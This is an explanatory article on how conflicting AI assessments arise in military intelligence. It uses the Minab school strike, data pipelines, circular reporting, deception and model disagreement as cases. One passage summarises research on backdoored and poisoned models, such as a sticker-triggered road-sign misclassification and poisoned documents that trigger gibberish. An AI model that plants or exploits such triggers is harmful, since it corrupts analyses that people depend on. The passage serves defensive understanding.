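# Conflicting AI analyses and decision paralysis in intelligence and military planning

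## Who produces the assessments and what counts as paralysis

Governments and armed forces act on assessments, which are judgments about what is true or likely, given to decision-makers. Several organisations may assess the same question at once. By late 2026, many of them do part of that work with AI systems that are from different companies and use different data, and these systems can contradict one another. For example, one analysis may point to an imminent attack and another to a routine exercise.

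Such contradictions may cause decision paralysis, in which a commander or government fails to decide before the chance to act usefully has passed, even though deciding on the available information would have been better. The opposite danger is that people act on a wrong analysis because nothing contradicted it. A remedy for one can easily make the other worse, so it matters which is more common and under what conditions.

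### From collection to decision

An assessment usually starts with a question, such as whether a neighbouring army is preparing to attack. Satellites and drones take pictures, antennas pick up radio and telephone traffic, officers talk to informants, and other staff read newspapers and social media. A minister or a general can use little of this material in its raw form. Specialists sort, translate and label it, analysts work out what it means, and a briefer or a written report conveys the result to whoever decides. Where software does some of the analysis, its data pipeline is the series of steps from collection through labelling and storage to the input of a model.

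In the United States, several agencies share this work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses imagery, and the National Security Agency intercepts and analyses signals. All-source analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and elsewhere combine these specialist analyses with reports from informants and open sources to reach an overall judgment. An agency that disagrees with a joint assessment can put its disagreement on record as a dissent. Military commands collect intelligence with their own drones and aircraft, and their planners use assessments to develop courses of action, the options a commander or government can choose between.

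Decision support systems date from the 1970s. These programs sort information, make predictions or propose options for a human who decides. Early developers relied on elaborate decision trees, while newer systems learn patterns from data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe current uses in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Image models identify tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds. Other models analyze radar, thermal and seismic data, or telephone calls and emails, and vendors advertise large language models for drafting briefings and reports. Software then combines the data streams into one picture of the situation, and can also generate and rank courses of action.

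Some products do most of this at once. Palantir, an American software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Vision models detect and track vehicles and buildings, while language-processing models search text for hostile actors, places and intentions. Users can ask questions in plain English or set rules that trigger an alert. Much of this description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without checking it. Other tools are much narrower, such as that of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media and has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues consider the reliability of its system unclear.

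They argue more broadly that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. The kind of AI also matters when systems disagree. If a face-matching tool places an officer at a base and a language model's summary of intercepted calls places him elsewhere, the two programs can fail for unrelated reasons. Whoever resolves the conflict needs to know what kind of software produced each answer. A platform that merges everything into a single picture may make that harder, since the commander could see a map with no sign that two of the underlying models gave conflicting results.

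### Deployment in late 2026

The most detailed public figures are American. The Pentagon's main platform of this type is the Maven Smart System, also from Palantir, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up target selection. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The department raised the ceiling of the Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary directed officials to make the system a formal, lasting programme by the end of the fiscal year. The user counts don't show how many assessments depend on the software or how heavily they depend on it.

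The change most relevant to conflicting analyses is in the underlying models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*), but Anthropic was the only frontier vendor authorised on the most highly classified networks. Its Claude model had been part of the military's main intelligence and data systems since 2024, where it helped sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets, according to BBC reporting summarised by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

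The two sides then disagreed over how Claude could be used. Anthropic wanted contract terms prohibiting its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

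On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its highest-classification networks from one to eight. Its January strategy also requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who report the expansion in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the department did not add evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. If they are right, commands are receiving several models whose typical errors in military work nobody has identified, and an officer who sees two of them disagree would have little basis for deciding which to believe.

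Accounts of how fast the Pentagon stopped using Claude do not quite agree. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the Maven part had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, as summarized by 吳, said that personnel were still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, perhaps as part of the remaining 10%. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with downloadable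 weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that people who build applications on the system choose the model themselves, in remarks that Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Two teams in one headquarters could therefore put the same question to different models without either knowing it. Michael welcomes the variety. He said that relying on one model was a mistake whoever supplied it, because the lead in the industry changes every month, and he told Vincent that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. This is a reason to buy several models in case one supplier falls behind, but a department could buy eight for that reason and still consult only one on any given question.

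AI is widely used on unclassified networks, but its uses there are limited. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for generative AI, at the end of August 2026. One official with access told Vincent that everyone on the team must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where users could not build agents or connect the portal to an inbox.

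### The argument that automation slows decisions

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that more prediction from more machines can make deciding harder. They divide a decision into four parts. Data is information about the world. Prediction uses the data to fill in missing information, so a program that labels a blurred shape as a missile launcher is making a prediction even though the launcher is already there. Judgment settles what is valuable, including how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack. Action carries out the choice. Military writers know roughly the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

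Machine learning makes prediction easier. On this account, that raises the demand for judgment, because somebody has to decide what each prediction is worth. Sometimes a commander can decide in advance. If rules can specify which action follows from which prediction, a machine can apply one judgment to thousands of cases, and control becomes more centralized. Goldfarb and Lindsay think logistics and administration are like this, with plentiful data and clear goals. Where goals are clear but data is thin, they expect machines to make serious errors, such as firing on the wrong target. They think humans have the advantage in strategy and command, where data is thin and judgments are hard. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but still require difficult judgments, so people and machines must work together on them, and the human part takes a lot of effort.

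If nobody can make the judgments beforehand, people throughout the force have to make them as predictions arrive, including junior officers, other agencies and allies, who bring their own priorities and readings of the situation. Each becomes a potential veto player, someone whose refusal can stop a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to encourage either decision paralysis, by which they mean second-guessing and reluctance to take bold action, or bargaining in which each office trades support to protect its own interests. An enemy has reason to make this worse by poisoning data, spreading disinformation or presenting targets that are morally hard to strike. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), keeps the core of this argument. War often lacks the good data and clear judgment that AI prediction depends on, and they expect friction and chronic controversy as a result.

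The argument is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The 2020 essay draws on economics and the history of military technology. It does not measure how long any headquarters took to decide, with or without AI, and it predates the use of language models in military commands. Pentagon officials now credit Maven with better and faster decisions and point to the pace of strikes on Iran. This does not necessarily refute Goldfarb and Lindsay, because striking a type of target that commanders have already approved is close to their case of judgment fixed in advance, unlike deciding whether to start a war.

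Their use of the word "paralysis" also needs to be more precise, because reluctance to take bold action is sometimes wise. Meaningful support for the hypothesis would come from cases in which a decision came too late because analyses conflicted, and in which the people involved could have done better by deciding sooner with what they had. Late decisions when all the analyses agreed would count against it, as would sound and timely decisions despite open disagreement. In their account, the veto players are people, so two contradictory outputs would not stop anything unless someone with the power to object adopted one of them.

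### Three kinds of conflict

In a hypothetical case, a hostile state has moved a missile brigade out of its barracks, and a commander whose airfield is within range wants to know whether the brigade will launch within a day. Agency A runs an image classifier over satellite pictures and estimates the probability at 80%. Agency B uses a model that analyses intercepted signals and estimates it at 30%. Agency C uses a language model to read written reports and estimates it at 55%. The commander can leave the aircraft where they are, disperse them to other airfields, or strike the brigade first.

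Assessments conflict when they address the same question and cannot all be right, or when they recommend incompatible actions. The simplest conflict is over facts. Agency A's classifier labels six vehicles beside the launchers as fuel trucks, while Agency C has a report that they carry water. At most one of these claims is true of any given truck, and a better photograph or a reliable witness could settle the question.

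Conflicts over probabilities are harder to settle. The agencies might agree on every vehicle and every radio message and still differ on how likely a launch is. A launch the next morning would not prove Agency B's 30% wrong, since events with that probability happen three times in ten. Only a record of many forecasts can show whose estimates are reliable. Agency A's 80% may also be poorly founded. Analysts rate the basis for a judgment separately from the probability, as a confidence level, and an 80% that rests on one cloudy image would deserve a low rating.

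The third kind of disagreement is over recommended actions, and it can arise even when everyone agrees about the brigade. Two planners who both accept the 55% estimate may still disagree about whether to disperse the aircraft. One favours dispersal because losing the aircraft would be a disaster, while the other opposes it because it would show the enemy how the force reacts. They differ over judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and better sensors will not resolve their disagreement.

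Assessments can also differ widely without any conflict over action. Whether they support different actions depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the harm each mistake would do. Suppose dispersal has so few drawbacks that it is worth ordering at any probability above 20%. All three agencies' estimates exceed that threshold, so the gap between 30% and 80% makes no difference to the choice. For a first strike the threshold might be 90%, and all three estimates fall below it. The estimates support different actions only if the threshold is between 30% and 80%, such as 50%. A commander who has not worked out a threshold cannot tell which of these situations applies, and may spend hours on a disagreement that does not affect the order.

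Analysts and planners often leave out the numbers. American intelligence agencies encourage analysts to express probability in words. *Value of Precision* adds that US military doctrine tells planners to look for the courses of action with the least risk and the best chance of success, but not necessarily to state either. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan, and they reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Senior officials cited that judgment for weeks as they debated whether to go ahead, as Friedman (2019) recounts in *War and Chance*. Kennedy later resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly. With such wording, two people can disagree about the odds without realizing it, or argue over a plan when their estimates are the same. Numerical estimates can mislead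 too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found the intuitions of national security officials to be "overwhelmingly overconfident". Two overconfident experts will look further apart than their evidence warrants.

### Paralysis and justified delay

Whether a commander who does nothing for six hours is paralyzed depends on what the wait is for. If a satellite will pass over the brigade in that time and its pictures could change the order, waiting may be the best choice. Delay is justified when the expected benefit of more information outweighs the expected harm from waiting, which here includes the chance that the missiles are launched in the meantime. Waiting has no benefit if the new pictures could not change anyone's estimate enough to cross the threshold, or if the staff spends the six hours asking the three agencies to restate what they have already said.

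Paralysis means that nobody chose, or that the choice came too late. If dispersal takes four hours, for example, an order given three hours before the launch saves only some of the aircraft. A commander who decides to leave the aircraft in place is not paralyzed. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a commander was paralyzed or chose to wait, because one who dithered looks prudent if the brigade goes back to its barracks, and one who waited for good reason looks negligent if it fires. A fair judgment depends on what the commander knew at the time, what further information was coming, and how much harm waiting was likely to do. Historical records seldom include all of this, so paralysis is hard to demonstrate.

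## How separate data pipelines produce different pictures

Agencies A and B put the chance of a launch by the missile brigade at 80% and 30%. The difference may come from their data rather than their models, since the records they used could cover different hours, vehicles or even brigades. People made choices at every step between the sensor and the model's input, often years ago and for some other purpose, and two agencies rarely make all of those choices the same way.

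### Where the records part

Agency A's satellite photographs a field where a brigade has parked its vehicles, so A knows the vehicles are there but not what the crews are saying. Agency B intercepts the crews' radio traffic. If the crews have orders to stay off the radio, B collects almost nothing, and a model trained on ordinary traffic may classify the day as calm.

The two agencies also collect at different times. Suppose A's picture dates from 10:00 this morning, while B's intercepts date from yesterday evening and waited overnight for translation. Both assessments reach the commander at noon. If the crews began fuelling at dawn, 30% may have been a good estimate yesterday and 80% a good one today. The commander can spot this only if each record shows when the data was collected as well as when it was reported.

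Analysts then label the material. A's analysts may tag any long, covered vehicle as a probable launcher, while B's may tag radio traffic as an exercise unless it contains certain words. These tags become the model's input and, later, its training data. If a building changes hands, its old tag stays until someone removes it.

Matching reports to the same object is a subtler problem. A files its records by site number and B by unit call sign, so a person or a program must decide which records belong together. If nobody matches them, the commander's map may show one brigade as two. If they are matched wrongly, intercepts showing little activity by a sister unit still in barracks end up in the file of the brigade in the field, and B's 30% is a fair estimate about the wrong unit. For fixed sites, the American military relies on a "basic encyclopedia" number for each entry in the Defense Intelligence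 Agency's target database. Each entry also has an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). These numbers work well for matching reports as long as a site's boundaries don't change.

Secrecy further limits what A and B can share. B may hold an intercept that would settle the question but be unable to show it to A, because releasing it could reveal to the enemy which radio link B listens to. B can still send its 30% figure without the reason for it, but A's analysts then can't tell which team is missing evidence.

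Finally, each agency decides how high an estimate must be before it alerts anybody. This threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also hide analyses that would cast doubt on an alarm. Suppose all three agencies send an alert only when their estimate exceeds 50%. A and C report their estimates of 80% and 55%, but B doesn't report its 30%. The commander sees two warnings that average 67.5% and no sign that B disagrees, although the average of all three estimates is 55%.

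### Circular reporting

Separate pipelines can also produce more agreement than the evidence supports. In circular reporting, information from one source reaches a decision-maker by two routes and appears to come from two sources. An informant might tell both Agency A's liaison officer and an allied service that the brigade has drawn live warheads. Both write reports, and Agency C's language model treats them as coming from separate sources.

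Counting the same report twice can have a large effect. Suppose the chance of a launch was 20% before the informant spoke, and such a report is four times as likely if a launch is coming as if it is not. The report raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or a probability of 50%. Anyone who mistakes a copy of it for an independent report multiplies the odds by four again, to 4:1, or 80%.

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger gained support in this way before the 2003 invasion. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about such an attempt, which seemed to back up what American agencies had heard from another foreign service. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, Washington learned in March 2003 that the French assessment was based on the same forged documents that the United States had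 given to UN inspectors.

An analyst can sometimes tell from the wording that one report copies another. Language models probably make this harder, because their summaries reword the original and may leave out its source. The remedy is to tag each claim with its original source and keep that tag at every level of reporting. Agencies have a good reason to resist this, because they protect informants by hiding their identities from other agencies. One informant can therefore appear in two services' files under different code names.

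### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States fired the missiles at the school because of a targeting mistake.

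The number of dead took months to settle. Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026) lists the figures that Iranian state media and officials gave on the first day: 5, then 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85, and 108 students by evening. The next day, Minab's prosecutor said 165 students had died. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had, according to Reuters (2026). By 4 March state media were reporting 168 deaths, while Human Rights Watch could confirm only 57 names, 48 of them apparently children, during what Inkstick describes as a near-total internet shutdown. Amnesty International (2026) also gave 168 deaths, including more than 100 children. By then American newspapers were citing Iranian officials and state media for a toll of at least 175.

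In April the prosecutor cut the official total from 168 to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has the best-documented count. By 8 October it had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, still cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 was the earlier figure for everyone killed, someone may have relabelled that total as a count of children.

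By 2026 the building had looked like a school for years. A fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images the Times reviewed show that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post found an outdoor play area in images from as early as 2017. Air Force Times noted that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

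Central Command, the American headquarters running the war, received Defense Intelligence Agency coding that still marked the building as a military target, and officers there created the strike coordinates from that outdated data. Sources gave the Post differing accounts of what the building was supposed to be. One said officials had identified it as a factory and approved it for attack. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether someone had confused the two.

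Another American record of the same site was more accurate. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The tool had no link to the authoritative target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained to the defense secretary in July that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. If the reviewers checked the entry mainly against files with the same origin, their work was a form of circular reporting, because they put a newer date on an old judgment without adding evidence.

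The system centres on MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated successor, MARS (the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System), is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so Minab was not an isolated case.

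The age of the imagery explains less of the error than it seems to. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence, the entrances and the play area were all there by then. If the figure is right, the military had a picture of a school labeled as a military site, and people relied on the label.

The reason the label lasted so long is uncertain. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentary, suggests as an assumption that the whole compound had a single basic encyclopedia number from before the fence went up, so the school would have inherited the base's status. That would be another case of the matching problem. It is also unclear who was responsible for the update. A person familiar with the process told the Post that it was probably Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence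 Agency. Divided responsibility had contributed to a similar error in 1999, when an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had identified the wrong building from old maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the target.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". This fits poorly with Albergotti's earlier account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which said that reviewers holding only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The reviewers may have had no reason to suspect a school, but on CNN's account their superiors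 had been warned that the intelligence was out of date.

Two American records contradicted each other for almost seven years, and nobody who approved the strike is known to have seen both. An alert that a file is old is a much weaker warning than a note that the building has become a school, especially when many files are old. Commanders who ignored the alerts might have ignored the note too, but military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list, which seems more likely. The disagreement did not delay the strike because it never reached the people deciding, but it could have prevented a disaster if they had seen it.

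### What investigators have established

None of these findings comes from a published official report. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April, and the command's head said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for its usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence, and that only a few officers could see the interviews with those involved. One US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders still striking Iran could not learn from interviews that might have helped them avoid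 another strike like the one in Minab.

The public account therefore depends on anonymous officials talking to a few newsrooms, and some of the reports overlap. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with the story of the 2019 note, but says the Defense Intelligence Agency gave its response to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times may have been carrying a Bloomberg article, in which case the two outlets' reports would rest on the same interviews and would not be independent confirmation.

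The US government also had conflicting assessments of whose missile hit the school. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, an official told the Associated Press (2026). But the CIA first told President Trump that the missile did not look American, because its fins seemed too low for a Tomahawk. According to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, videos from other angles showed within 24 hours that it was a Tomahawk. The correction did not change Trump's mind. He had already settled on the version he heard first, that Iran was responsible, and he repeated it in public.

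### The role of AI in the strike

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. No public evidence shows that it did. Maven was used in the campaign, in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Post's sources said the software suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But the military label on the building appears to be much older than the campaign. A former senior defense official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list, and officials told the Times that new technology was an unlikely cause.

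Bloomberg's September investigation describes an indirect role for AI in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Калинин's Russian-language summary, *Удар США по школе в Иране* (2026), reports that Maven combines data from more than 150 sources and that some Central Command staff expected it to detect stale or contradictory intelligence on its own. It did not do so for Minab. Erfan (2026) covers the same investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes well beyond the findings. The article itself lists three failures: outdated intelligence, reliance on Maven to do in minutes what had taken staff hours, and the loss of people whose job was to protect civilians. Central Command's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian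 school* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that such teams had helped compile the no-strike lists that include schools.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could help, but the function can compare only the records Maven receives. Nobody has said publicly whether the tool with the 2019 note feeds into Maven. If it does not, the function would miss a contradiction recorded there, even though Maven draws on 150 sources.

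Albergotti makes a stronger case for AI, arguing that it would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. This is plausible if someone tells the system to look. But by Albergotti's account, reviewers would normally have requested an image comparison only after noticing something odd about a site, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one at Minab. The staff who trusted Maven to raise the alarm failed in a similar way, because each check depended on a different one finding the problem first.

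### Disagreement created by deception

Neglect caused the contradiction over Minab, but an enemy can create one deliberately. Each collection method detects a particular kind of evidence, such as a shape, a radio signal or a written claim. An enemy who fakes only one kind leaves the others unchanged, so the sources can contradict each other.

In June 2021, ship-tracking signals appeared to show a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and sailing to within a few kilometres of Sevastopol, the headquarters of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported at the time that live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. An analyst with only the tracking data would have seen a serious provocation, while the webcams alone would have shown nothing unusual. Comparing the two sources revealed that someone had falsified the tracks.

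A thorough deceiver tries to prevent such contradictions. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to persuade Germany that the main attack would come at the Pas-de-Calais. They built dummy landing craft for reconnaissance aircraft to photograph, broadcast false radio traffic, and sent reports through double agents. One agent, Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, had invented a network of 27 sub-agents. To German intelligence, many informants seemed to be confirming one another, but a single British operation was writing all their reports. Analysts can therefore trust agreement between methods only to the extent that an enemy would have found it hard to arrange.

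When training data is corrupted, the sensor reports accurately but the model misinterprets the report. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg altered part of the training data for a road-sign recognition model. The model performed normally on ordinary signs but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker for a speed limit sign. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. These are laboratory results, and gibberish is easier to notice than a false report, but they show why normal performance in tests cannot rule out tampering. A second model trained on different data might expose the error, but one trained on the same corrupted files could repeat it.

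Deception could also explain the gap between Agencies A and B. Dummy launchers in the field would push A's estimate up to 80% and leave B's at 30%, because dummies have no crews to talk on the radio. Real launchers with crews under orders to stay silent would produce the same two numbers. The commander should discount A's estimate in the first case and B's in the second. The staff cannot tell from the percentages which case they face, so they would need other evidence, such as whether the vehicles are giving off engine heat.

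## Why models disagree about the same data

Even if the three agencies repaired their pipelines and worked from the same photographs, intercepts and reports on the missile brigade, their models could still disagree. There are usually several ways for a model to get the training cases right, and developers end up with one of them partly by chance. A single language model can also give different answers to the same question.

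### Equally accurate models with different answers

Developers train a classifier on examples with known answers, adjusting it until it makes few mistakes. Many models may make about the same small number of mistakes and still label individual cases differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and propose two ways to measure it.

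Both compare a baseline model, the one an organisation would normally deploy, with every competing model whose error rate is higher by no more than a small margin, ε. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single competitor contradicts it. If $h_0$ is the baseline, $S$ the set of competitors and $x_1$ to $x_n$ the cases, then

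$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\}$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\}$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two models disagree about a case and 0 if they agree.

For example, Agency A wants to sort ten vehicles into launchers and trucks, and has three models that each get eight right.

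| Model | Vehicles it gets wrong | Vehicles it labels differently from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 2 | none |
| Second | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Third | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |

Vehicles 1 to 5 each get a different label from at least one competing model, so ambiguity is 50%, meaning that half the labels depend on which model A happened to deploy. The second model contradicts the baseline on four vehicles and the third on two, so discrepancy, the largest share of labels that a single swap could change, is 40%. All three models are 80% accurate, so accuracy gives A no reason to prefer one.

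Accuracy does limit the disagreement. When there are only two possible labels and two models disagree about a vehicle, one of them must be wrong. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. In the example, that limit is 2 × 20% = 40%, and the second model reaches it.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many cases in real data. In a dataset used to predict whether people would reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

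Those were simple linear models. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, which are closer to what Agency A would use. They trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on which model was used ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models.

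Some of this disagreement reflects tests with too few images to show which models are worse. For one network design, accuracy on the breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16%, yet there were too few images to show that any of the models was worse than the others. An agency with few confirmed photographs of a rare launcher would have the same difficulty. Better models agree more often. When a larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Unanimous models can still be wrong, and some images were misclassified by all 50.

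Agencies often need probabilities rather than labels. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures by counting two models' estimates as conflicting only when they differ by at least a chosen amount. A conflict matters to a commander only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

### Models that pass the same test and then diverge

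Suppose every launcher in the training photographs stands on sand. One model might learn to detect the launcher's shape and another to detect the sand. If the test photographs come from the same collection, both models score well. They disagree once the launchers move into a forest.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may still behave very differently in use, with defects that vary from one model to the next. In an ordinary mismatch between training and use, by contrast, the data contains a misleading pattern that any model would tend to learn. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model trained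 on those pictures would tend to do the same, so comparing two of them would reveal little. D'Amour and colleagues changed arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, which fixes its chance elements, and then stress-tested the models under altered conditions. They found signs of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record models.

A recent experiment in speech recognition, which an agency might use to transcribe intercepted calls, shows how large the effect can be. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection.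 The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice, so anyone choosing by audiobook test score would have picked it. The study covers only English and one family of models, but a model four times larger showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

War constantly produces unfamiliar conditions, some of which the enemy creates on purpose. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a target recogniser that does well in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage. To study such failures, Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, built six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather, and trained a detector on each. Testers can prepare for fog this way, but they can't collect pictures of camouflage that the enemy hasn't used yet. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled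 Systems* (2025) warns that testers may be unable to cover all foreseeable conditions and uncommon scenarios. Two classifiers could therefore agree throughout peacetime exercises and first contradict each other in combat.

Missing information causes similar trouble for language models. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 tactical scenarios while hiding more and more of the facts. Their decisions held up fairly well at first and then collapsed. When the testers hid the terrain and the nearby civilians but left the troop numbers visible, the models often just compared the numbers. Several models could agree for that reason, and their agreement would then give a commander no reason to trust the answer.

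### Asking the same model twice

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely ones. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one, but Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models says that even this does not guarantee identical answers. One different word early in an answer can change the rest of it. Agency C's 55% might therefore be just one of a range of answers from 40% to 70%, and the commander would not know unless C asked again.

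*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers gave five models, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked each to advise the president in its own words. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, the default. The researchers compared every pair of answers and repeated the exercise 20 times per model.

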